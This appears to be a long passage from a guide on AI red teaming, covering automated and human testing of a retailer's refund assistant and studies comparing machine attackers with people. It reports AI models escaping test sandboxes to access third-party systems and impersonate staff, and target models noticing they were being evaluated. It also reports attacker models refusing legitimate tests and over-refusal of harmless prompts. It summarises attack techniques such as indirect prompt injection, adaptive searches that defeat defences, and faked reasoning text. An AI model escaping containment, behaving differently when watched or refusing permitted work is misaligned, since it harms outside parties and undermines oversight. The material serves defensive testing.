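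Wallace and colleagues describe a subtler false positive. One defender had instructions never to use emojis or symbols, and a program checked its output. An attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. They report that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous edge cases. Rewarding an attacker on a judge's verdict predictably leads to this, because the attacker gets the same reward for a judge's mistake as for a real failure. A defender trained on the same verdicts may also learn to satisfy the judge instead of resisting attacks.

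Erdem's study contained an error in the other direction. An early draft reported that Claude refused to continue in 42% of its runs. A check of the full logs showed that all 91 recorded "refusals" were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The software had labelled almost any server error as a refusal. The errors cut short 39 of the 100 runs, and Erdem withdrew the figure. No model in the study persisted in refusing after a reminder that the test was authorised, so the draft had credited Claude with a safeguard that it did not show.

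Model judges bring other problems. In the Dreadnode exercise, one model, Kimi 2.5, acted as both attacker and judge, so any error about what counts as harm could affect both the attacks and the verdicts. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in a thousand will produce about 20 false alarms in the retailer's 20,000 attacks, perhaps more than the number of real failures. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks against GPT-5.6, the judge recorded a single success, and a person who checked it found that the judge was wrong.

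False negatives are harder to catch, since nobody has a reason to read a transcript marked harmless. The security lead should read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the others that includes some from every cell of the coverage table. They should decide whether each transcript is harmful before seeing the judge's verdict. The sample also provides the error rates needed to correct the headline figure. The log should list invalid attacks and unfinished runs separately.

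### How automated runs go wrong

Automated red teaming still produces near-duplicate attacks, a problem Perez and colleagues found in 2022. Ten thousand rewordings of one refund request test little more than the original request does. Padmakumar and colleagues measure repetition by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the similarity between pairs. A person can often spot the repetition sooner by reading fifty attacks in a row.

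An attacking model may also refuse to attack. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the Dreadnode paper, told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes mistook a legitimate test for a harmful request and refused to build it. Models with strong safeguards tend to refuse the most sensitive subjects, such as self-harm or chemical weapons. If a tool records these refusals as failed attacks, the target will look safest in the areas that were tested least. OpenAI used an internal model without the usual refusals for some of its experiments, though Padmakumar and colleagues showed that even a safety-trained model can become an effective attacker. The retailer's lead should count the attacker's refusals in each cell and change the attacker if there are many.

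The target model may detect that it is being tested. On a set of evaluations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned more often than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded or monitored. The AI Security Institute saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had detected the test in 3.2% of runs in one evaluation and 9% in another. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

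The fall is hard to interpret, because the model may notice tests less often or may just write about them less. In one of Apollo's assessments, the model was also completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. OpenAI found almost no reasoning about being tested when it replayed real conversations, which is a good argument for realistic test material. The retailer's copy of the shop should therefore have plausible customer names and order histories.

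The last problem is overfitting to a known suite. Developers train against published tests, directly or indirectly, and scores rise until the tests no longer distinguish one model from another. On OpenAI's fixed set of injection attacks through connected apps, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000. Li and colleagues found that attacks from two older public suites, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, now succeed at most 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the part of their new suite that plants malicious instructions, attacks succeeded 64.7% and 62.0% of the time.

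That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked against a trial assistant, so their suite is harder than a random collection, and it covers stored files that the older suites omit. But the trial assistant ran on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the attacks were not specific to the model being tested. A buyer who saw only the two older scores would have had no warning of these attacks.

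### What to run at each release, and what to run continuously

A suite that no longer finds anything new can still detect the return of an old fault. Engineers call this regression testing. The retailer should run its regression suite whenever it changes the model version, the written instructions, the filters or the tools. The suite should include every attack that has worked, along with reworded variants, and run each one several times. It should also test the tools directly, for example by attempting to issue a refund of $201.

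The test suite also needs legitimate requests, because an assistant that refuses everyone will pass every attack test. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, down slightly from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. But it answered 98.9% of harmless biology prompts without an unnecessary refusal, up from 91.7%. A developer might accept that trade-off, but would need both kinds of test to know about it.

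A new model may have weaknesses that replaying old attacks won't reveal. The retailer should therefore also run an adaptive attacker before the launch and before any change of model or tools. Giving the attacker the same budget each time makes the results comparable across releases.

Adaptive attacks should continue after launch, because outsiders will keep inventing techniques while the assistant stays the same. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100, a standard AI chip, for about 80 years. The company has committed to continuing automated red teaming throughout deployment, and to reproducing, fixing and retesting reported jailbreaks. However, the Institute's findings show that even this much effort left gaps.

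The retailer needs far less. It could run an attacker every night against the isolated copy, alert the security lead to any new kind of successful attack, and add each confirmed one to the regression suite. Someone has to be responsible for reviewing the alerts. Help Net Security warns that people can easily mistake a dashboard with 232 critical findings for security, when the judge may have got some of those findings wrong.

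### Who answers for the test itself

Automated attacks can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments during evaluations. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the government's AI Security Institute.

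*Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). The head of the testing firm Irregular said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, and that the firm corrected this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*).

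The vendor and the company that commissions the test are both partly responsible if a model gets out, even if the cause was a configuration error. The vendor builds the test environment. The company chooses the model, the goal and the vendor, and can demand proof of isolation before anything runs. The organisation whose systems the model entered had no say in any of this. The retailer should name an owner for the test, as it did for the launch. Here that is the security lead, who cannot pass the role to the vendor by contract.

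The owner's first task is to establish which systems the test may attack. The retailer can permit attacks on its own shop, but not on its payment processor or delivery company, and it should check what the model's developer allows. A test on a live system needs separate permission. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that ran an office vending machine, then attack the real agent. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item, ordered another item to be sold at a loss, and cancelled another customer's order. If the retailer ran a similar test on its live site, a customer might not receive a parcel.

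Isolation means that an attack cannot reach anything outside the test, even if the attacking model tries. The copy of the shop should have no route to the internet, no working passwords and a dummy payment system. Before every run, the owner should try to connect from the copy to an outside address and check that the attempt fails. A refund test does not need an internet connection. Security researchers may want one for realism in their own tests, and Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI companies and security firms are reconsidering how they run such tests. The attack tool and its library of working attacks also need protection, which is why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

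Stop rules limit the damage when isolation fails. Erdem's software ended each run after 25 steps, cut off any command after 300 seconds and blocked about 14 dangerous commands. The retailer's tool should stop automatically if it detects an outside connection or a real customer's record, and a named person should be on call to stop it manually. Alarms matter even in a careful laboratory. During one impossible task at the AI Security Institute, a security alert revealed that GPT-5.6 had run code on an external service. After any such event, the owner should preserve the logs, tell whoever was affected, and suspend the tests until someone has found the cause.

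## Running human-led red teaming

Automated attacks mostly search for failures that somebody has already listed, so the retailer's security lead also needs human testers who might notice failures missing from the list. For instance, a call-centre worker could point out that customers often get refunds by reporting a failed delivery, a method nobody had included in the test plan.

### Choosing and briefing the team

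The lead starts from the threat model and looks for people who know how each kind of attacker works. The retailer's team might consist of a fraud investigator, two call-centre workers, an engineer who knows the refund system, a contractor who specialises in prompt injection, and a customer who shops in Spanish.

The right mix depends on the product. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, but gave more weight to misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Any such choice is a prediction about which harms will occur, as CSET points out, and a wrong prediction leaves some harms untested.

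A team may need speakers of other languages even when a model's safety training carries over from English. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, found that it carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch in Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model. But cultures differ in what they consider harmful, and a translated English test will not reveal those differences.

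The brief tells testers what the assistant does, which safeguards it has, which harms to prioritize, what is off limits and how to record a finding. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) offers questions for planning an exercise. The wording of the brief also affects the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises with human testers, had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the 45 versions to an automated attacker.

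Of 20,812 usable attempts on five models, 21.7% succeeded when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as switching target models (1.31).

The attackers in this experiment were software, and people may respond differently. The examples and definitions were also part of the five original texts, so something else in those texts may explain the differences. The brief with the highest success rate is not always the best one, since testers who copy its examples may find more failures of fewer kinds. The retailer's lead could give half the team a broad brief and the other half a detailed one, and should attach both briefs to the results. Feffer and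 colleagues consider a success rate impossible to interpret without the instructions the testers were given.

### Access, time and the signed opinion

Testers can attack an early model without safeguards, a nearly finished system, or the product that customers already use. Ahmad and colleagues note that developers can learn the underlying risk from early access, but the findings may be obsolete by launch. Testing the live product gives the most realistic results, but customers have already been exposed to the risk by then. The retailer's team should mainly attack the launch version in the copy of the shop. Attacking a second copy with the filters off would show how much the filters contribute, a comparison that CSET recommends.

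The limits on access must also cover any AI agents the testers use. In October 2026, agents in an outside firm's evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, according to the group's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

Feffer and colleagues found exercises with time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. If the retailer allows ten working days, the team could explore freely for two, spend six on the planned targets and anything promising from the first two, and use the last two to repeat and review the attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They also advise trying simple methods first, because real attackers usually do.

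The team then reviews its findings together. The contractor may regard a duplicate refund as a curiosity, but a call-centre worker knows it happens whenever a parcel arrives in two boxes. Some findings will fall outside every existing rule. When this happens at OpenAI, staff decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave.

Finally, the lead signs an opinion and gives it to the operations director. It might read:

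> Six testers attacked the launch version for ten working days. They obtained improper refunds by two routes, and one is still open. We did not test telephone orders or attacks by warehouse staff. The automated tool reported 31 failures. I read them all and rejected nine. I would keep refunds switched off until the engineers close the open route.

The director may disagree with the last sentence, but would have to do so knowingly.

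### Four forms of human testing

| Form | What it finds best | Main costs | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Attacks that combine several parts of a system | Salaries and tools | A detailed account of how this system fails, from people who share an employer with its makers |
| Contracted experts | Harms that only a specialist would recognise | Fees, secure access and support | An expert opinion on a narrow subject |
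| Public competition | Inventive attacks in large numbers | Prizes, a platform and a great deal of judging | Proof that weaknesses exist, and a comparison of models under the same rules |
| Affected users | Failures in ordinary use, and harms missing from the plan | Recruitment, payment and support | Evidence about these users' experience, but little about skilled attackers |

Microsoft's internal red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams. Because it examines whole systems, it can find faults unrelated to a model's answers. In one video-processing application, for example, an outdated component let an attacker's file reach internal resources. The account by Bullwinkel and colleagues consists of lessons and five case studies, so it illustrates what such a team can find but not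 how often.

Outside experts can supply knowledge that the developer lacks. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop biological experiments. External testers can also find problems that nobody was looking for. Red teamers found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Expert testing is expensive, but OpenAI recovers some of the cost by turning the testers' prompts into automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access can give the experts an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

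In a public competition, judging can take more effort than attacking. At the second Generative Red Team event, at DEF CON in August 2024, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports and earned $7,400, or $37 per report, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). The judges compare each decision to a small peer review. They sent most reports back after quick initial checks, most often because a report showed one instance of a known failure rather than a systematic flaw.

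The prizes also influenced what people looked for. To keep participants motivated, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic flaw. So many single-prompt jailbreaks followed that the judges stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. But the small prizes kept one frustrated security engineer in the contest, and that engineer later demonstrated systematic failures and earned $2,350.

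A larger competition tested AI agents against indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in emails, files or web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The $40,000 prize pool works out to about 15 cents per attempt, excluding platform and staff costs. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

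Every model failed at least once. The most resistant, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 0.5% of attempts, but those failures came from 13 of 37 scenarios. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the data, values competitions because people keep adapting their attacks, as real adversaries do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also suggests that the differences between models can help users choose one. The retailer could use the results this way without holding its own competition.

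These rates do not predict how often real attacks succeed. Unlike most outsiders, competitors saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. However, they could not adapt an attack over several turns. An earlier contest on the same platform allowed this, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) includes a conversation in which a tester obtained another patient's medical records.

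The agent competition now recurs, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Gray Swan, which owns the platform, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). CAISI is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to the NIST source of that title.

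Affected users can help the red team without attacking the system. CSET suggests releasing a system to a small group first and telling the red team how those people use it. If thirty of the retailer's customers each tried to return something, they might show that the assistant misunderstands exchanges, but they would probably not discover an instruction hidden in a receipt.

### What the leader answers for

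The lead chooses the targets and must know exactly what the team attacked. The DEF CON judges didn't learn that OLMo's safety filter had a looser setting than they expected until they were processing reports. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter setting would have guaranteed a refusal. Many of the reports therefore reflected that setting. The retailer's lead should compare the settings with the signed plan on the first morning.

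The lead also decides when to stop. Attacks may never stop working, so the lead may not be able to wait for that. In the agent competition, successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout, though many reused known methods and did not reveal new weaknesses. The retailer could set a fixed end date and extend it by a week if the team finds a new kind of improper refund in the last two days. If there is no time to extend, the opinion should say that the team was still finding new problems when it stopped.

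Severity is partly a matter of judgement, so the team should agree in advance on what counts as a violation. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. They write for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, but the advice is useful because separate scores let the team also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

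The user's intent also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker extracts it. For the retailer, a mistake that pays ordinary customers twice could cost more than a refund that an attacker gets after forty turns of manipulation, because many more people will encounter the mistake.

The lead's opinion should name what the team left out, such as "no telephone orders", so that the director knows what to fix or switch off. "Limited testing of other channels" is too vague to be much use. The lead is also responsible for the machine's findings, and should state how many of them a person checked and how many that person overturned.

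### Which judgements still need people

Judging whether an answer would actually help someone do harm can take an expert, because an alarming answer may be useless if a step is wrong, and a dull one may contain the only step an attacker lacked. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but was less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. They brought in specialists for content that neither they nor the model could assess. Padmakumar and colleagues likewise say that an expert must determine whether some of the violations their automated attacker found are harmful.

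Microsoft's observation dates from January 2025, and models have since become much better at specialist work. People may also find model output harder to judge than before, as Ahmad and colleagues expect this to require more knowledge as models become more capable. It is now reasonable to have a model check the technical content first, then have a specialist decide what a real attacker would gain from it. The lead should compare their verdicts on a sample before relying on either. Guidance on measuring this gain, known as uplift, is still in draft, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

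People also need to judge whether a workflow is unsafe in its setting. In one competition scenario, a hidden instruction made an email assistant mark a message as read. That is normally harmless, but this message contained a contract deadline, which the user would have missed. Once people had defined the action as harmful, software could do much of the scoring. A program checked what the assistant did, and a model assessed whether the assistant's reply concealed the attack.

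Replies in some settings are harder to judge by a rule. Microsoft's testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, and worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. The retailer's assistant may also get a request from a grieving customer to return a dead relative's birthday present, and a reply could follow the refund policy perfectly and still be cruel.

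People must also decide whether the threat model is wrong. At DEF CON, a participant with a background in policy research noticed that OLMo's published description could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. The judges changed the description to exclude this use. The flaw was partly in the model's stated purpose, so a tool that tested the model only against a fixed list of forbidden answers could have missed it.

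The lead can also ask a model to list ways of abusing, for example, a refund system, and the list will probably include several that the team forgot. But it will not account for the night shift approving refunds in batches unless someone supplies that detail, and somebody with authority still has to change the plan.

### Uneven skill, short deadlines and paid testers

The size of a red team is a poor measure of its ability. In the agent competition, one person wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If that person had not entered, the models might have looked considerably safer. Ganguli and colleagues saw a similar imbalance among their crowdworkers. The retailer's lead should record who spent how long on each target and have a second person attack anything that only one tester has tried. Pairing the contractor with a call-centre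 worker would also let them learn from each other.

Testers with short deadlines and poor access tend to try the same few obvious attacks. The DEF CON organisers planned their event in three months, and participants lacked some of the tools they needed to search systematically. If the retailer's director halves the testing time, the lead should drop whole targets and say which ones, because giving every target half the attention would hide the cut.

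Testers may also hesitate to criticise the company that pays them. Ahmad and colleagues say that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite and what access to give them. Paying for each finding creates a different problem, as the rush of $50 jailbreaks showed. The retailer can pay testers a fixed fee whatever they find and let them attach a dissent to the lead's opinion, but neither measure makes them independent in the sense formal assurance requires.

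### Looking after the testers

Red teamers often have to imagine themselves as the attacker, unlike people who review harmful material that others have made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent such distress. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real.

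Interviews in *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, indicate that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves. But Ganguli and colleagues report that their crowdworkers generally enjoyed the task.

The basic protections are inexpensive. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists warnings, breaks, mood monitoring, the right to opt out and a choice of topics. Ganguli and colleagues also paid workers for their time instead of setting quotas, so that they could stop without losing money.

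Pendse and colleagues borrow further measures from other professions. Actors use "de-roling" to separate themselves from a character, and a red teamer could do something similar by keeping a separate computer profile for attacks. Group debriefings let testers discuss how the work felt as well as what they found. Managers can vary assignments, limit exposure and employ support staff who understand the job. These proposals rest mainly on analogies with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, so they may not work as well for red teamers.

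Some protections for testers also limit what a test can find. One tester in the *AURA* study felt better using a prepared list of prompts, because "I didn't come up with this". But a tester who only runs a list no longer explores. The lead could use lists for the most distressing subjects and keep free exploration for volunteers.

Reviewers can still be exposed to disturbing material when software writes the attacks, because someone has to read the output. Feffer and colleagues encountered accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing such attacks. Tiredness is a risk even with milder material, since a reviewer reading their two-hundredth refund transcript of the day will probably miss things.

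### When human review is only a signature

If the automated tool flags 600 transcripts and the lead has four hours to approve them, each one gets 24 seconds. The report will list every finding as reviewed by a person, but that person will have done little more than accept what the tool flagged. Signing off on unread transcripts verges on "security theater", the phrase Feffer and Sinha used in 2024 when they warned against presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk.

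Agents make this more likely because they leave logs that Dziemian and colleagues consider too long and complex for people to inspect effectively in practice. A reviewer may therefore read only the machine's summary, which can be wrong. The DEF CON judges faced a similar problem with summaries written by people. When they spot-checked the underlying data, they found that it did not support the arguments in several reports.

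To reduce the reading, the lead can group near-duplicate transcripts and read a few from each group in full, including the tool logs. As in the automated run, reviewers should record their own verdict before seeing the machine's. The lead can also mix in twenty transcripts whose verdicts are known to be wrong. If a reviewer approves most of those verdicts, somebody else should repeat the review.

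Reviewers need the power to overturn a verdict and delay the report. They should also see the instructions given to the attacking model, because even if the verdict on every transcript is accurate, they can't tell from the verdicts that the instructions never mentioned receipts. If the lead has no time for any of this, the signed opinion should describe the machine's findings as unchecked.

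## What comparisons of machines and people show

The retailer's security lead now has an attack tool that runs every night and a team of six that needs ten working days. The operations director wants to know whether the tool could replace the team at the next release.

Four studies published between April 2025 and July 2026 compared automated attackers with people, and their results seem to conflict. Automation won by 22 percentage points in one and by 71 in another. In a third, people won by 31 points, and in the fourth an AI agent finished second in a field that included ten professionals. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they allowed each side to do.

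### Persistence and skill

The largest dataset comes from Crucible, a free website run by the security firm Dreadnode, where users try to make language models reveal hidden text or break other rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send the messages. They eventually solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of their work on it, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

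These rates don't reflect how many attempts a user needed. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, so persistence mattered a great deal, and automated sessions were much longer. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average can't cover all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total for all sessions. If the manual average is right, automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, still nine times as many as manual ones.

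In one automated session, a program took 614 attempts to get a protected database table out of a retailer's chatbot. Few people would have kept trying for that long. How much this matters to the retailer depends on its threat model. If the chatbot locks an account after ten suspicious requests, a single customer could never make 614 attempts, but a fraud ring with many accounts could.

The problem is made worse because the researchers inferred automation from behaviour, without asking the users. Their first rules labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and manual if it had ten or fewer. They then trained a classifier on these labels, and the number of requests became its strongest signal. Two language models reviewed the sessions that the classifier picked out, and a single vote was enough to count a session as automated. The definition of automation therefore partly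 included persistence, since somebody who gave up after three attempts counted as a manual tester, while somebody who pasted in hundreds of variations by hand might have counted as automated.

Skill probably explains some of the gap too. Users chose whether to automate, and few did. The paper gives the share as 5.2%, in one place of users and in another of attacks, but the data best match 5.2% of user-challenge pairs. Anyone who can write an attack program probably knows more about language models than the typical visitor, and may care more about winning. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41.1% never solved a challenge. Those casual visitors lower the manual average, but their results are a poor guide to what a professional could do by hand.

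Automated users had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so they did not do better just by choosing easier ones, though on some of the 25 only one or two automated users succeeded. The automated group includes users who combined manual and automated sessions on a challenge, but leaving them out would widen its lead, because they solved the challenge 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Many of these mixed users may have turned to automation only after failing to solve a hard challenge manually, so their lower rate doesn't mean that human involvement hurts.

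Successful manual users were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated users. This difference is also hard to interpret, because people rarely write a program for a problem they can solve in two minutes. Crucible is good evidence that systematic, persistent searching helps, but weak evidence that a tool would beat a skilled tester who had the same time and motivation.

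Dreadnode also builds automated attack tools, so it has an interest in the answer. Another of its papers, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), cites a benchmark of 70 challenges in which the best models solved up to 61% and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult tasks. That would make nightly testing very cheap, but it would not help with the 39% of challenges that the best model failed to solve.

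### One attacker against hundreds

People did better in a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues adapted the attack method that seemed most promising, and the success rate rose above 90% against most of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, an adaptive search worked 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a standard set of fixed attacks.

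The comparison so far is between adaptive and fixed attacks, and the adaptive ones were mostly automated. Information about the defence also helped. One search beat a defence called MELON 76% of the time without a description of how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with a full description.

The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a defence and a task. In the search, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks, using up to 800 queries to the target. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and people succeeded in all of them.

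However, a scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, and several hundred people might try. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, even though nearly all of them fail. The competition's figures fit this pattern. Nasr and colleagues list people's success rates for 30 combinations of model and defence, and in half of them fewer than 3% of submissions worked.

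The search, by contrast, ran only once per scenario. Results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers think several independent runs would have broken more scenarios. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which suggests the retailer would gain more by restarting its tool several times than by letting it run all night.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Three volunteers are too few to establish how a typical expert compares, but comparing individuals with the search gives a much closer result than 100% against 69%.

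In an appendix, Nasr and colleagues explain why they distrust simple comparisons of this kind. Participants ranged from experts to beginners, so an average would understate what a skilled attacker can do. Counting attempts is also misleading, because a person may think for ten minutes before making one, while a program can easily make hundreds. People, unlike programs, also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

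The rules also differed, mostly to people's disadvantage. Participants did not know which defence, if any, they faced. To score points, they had to make the model complete the user's original task as well as the attacker's, and they earned more for shorter attacks. The search only had to achieve the attacker's goal. The researchers counted human successes by that easier standard, although participants had been working towards the harder one.

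One run of a strong search left about nine scenarios unbroken, but somebody broke each of them. So if the retailer's tool fails to obtain a refund in one run, that is weak evidence that nobody else could.

### Access to the target

GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, produced the most lopsided result. In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. They reused scenarios from the agent competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025 rather than recruiting people for this comparison, and replaced the competitor's attack with a new one written by GPT-Red.

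The competitors had a different aim from GPT-Red, which had one target and worked through every scenario. They divided their time among 13 models with disguised names and could skip any scenario they found dull. The organisers added GPT-5.1 only at the start of the second main wave, and it received fewer attempts than any other model.

The 13% also seems to understate what the competitors achieved as a group. Claude Opus 4.5 held out in more scenarios than any other model, yet people broke it in 35% of scenarios, so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios in which they faced it. The 13% may be lower because it is an average over individual attacks. The technical paper by Wallace and colleagues discusses average success rates, whereas the announcement refers to a share of scenarios. If the scenarios were the same, the gap between GPT-Red and the whole group would be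 at most 49 points, and perhaps much smaller.

A further test showed that much of GPT-Red's lead over people came from practising on the target. The researchers gave the same scenarios to GPT-5.5, the model from which they had built GPT-Red. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without trying it out, and much better when it could query the target and revise its drafts. GPT-Red, which had trained with this kind of access, did better still.

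The competitors could also try an attack and read the agent's response before submitting it. But they learned whether the judges would accept it only when they submitted it, whereas GPT-Red's querying tool can return a judge's feedback on every draft. Nobody has tested how well people would do with that tool.

The retailer can give its own tool this advantage by letting it query the copy of the shop without limit. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the tool's success rate will then be higher than most outsiders could achieve against the live assistant.

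Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red is not necessarily better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. The evidence on its originality is mixed. An early version of GPT-Red discovered that it could plant text imitating the target model's reasoning, which the target then treated as its own. OpenAI considered the technique new, though another research group found it at about the same time and the human competitors were also using it. When Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attacks into 27 strategies, this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of 13,878 submissions. The example shows that a trained attacker can reach some of the same ideas as several hundred people, but not that it can go beyond them.

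### Searching without a fixed goal

In all three of those studies, the attackers worked toward goals set in advance. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, set the more open task of finding any serious weakness in a university's live computer network. The target was an ordinary network of about 8,000 machines, not an AI system, so the results apply only indirectly to red teaming a model. Still, having to decide where to look is closer to the retailer's situation than working from a list of goals.

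In a study presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each for about ten hours of work. They also ran several AI agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model sends other agents to investigate whatever looks promising. They gave each finding points for technical difficulty and severity.

One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, and nine of its 11 submissions (82%) were valid. Its rank did not depend much on the scoring formula, as it would have come second if scored only on severity and third if scored only on difficulty or on the number of valid findings. A second version, running entirely on GPT-5, came seventh with six valid findings out of 11. With one run of each version and only ten people, the researchers could not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

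The cost comparison also depends on the version of ARTEMIS. The paper's abstract contrasts $18 an hour for some versions with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them.

ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but together the ten found 49 distinct weaknesses. Most of these were each found by only one or two people, so each additional tester contributed something. The team cost $20,000 in fees, or about $410 per distinct weakness. The better version of ARTEMIS cost $944 and produced nine valid findings, at about $105 each. Ten runs would have cost less than half as much as the ten people, but nobody knows whether they would have matched the team's 49 distinct weaknesses or repeated the same nine findings.

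The professionals and ARTEMIS also missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page in a web browser. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, had trouble with the graphical page, reported some minor faults there and moved on. The professionals gave up on an older server because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers could not open its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected to that server from the command line and broke in.

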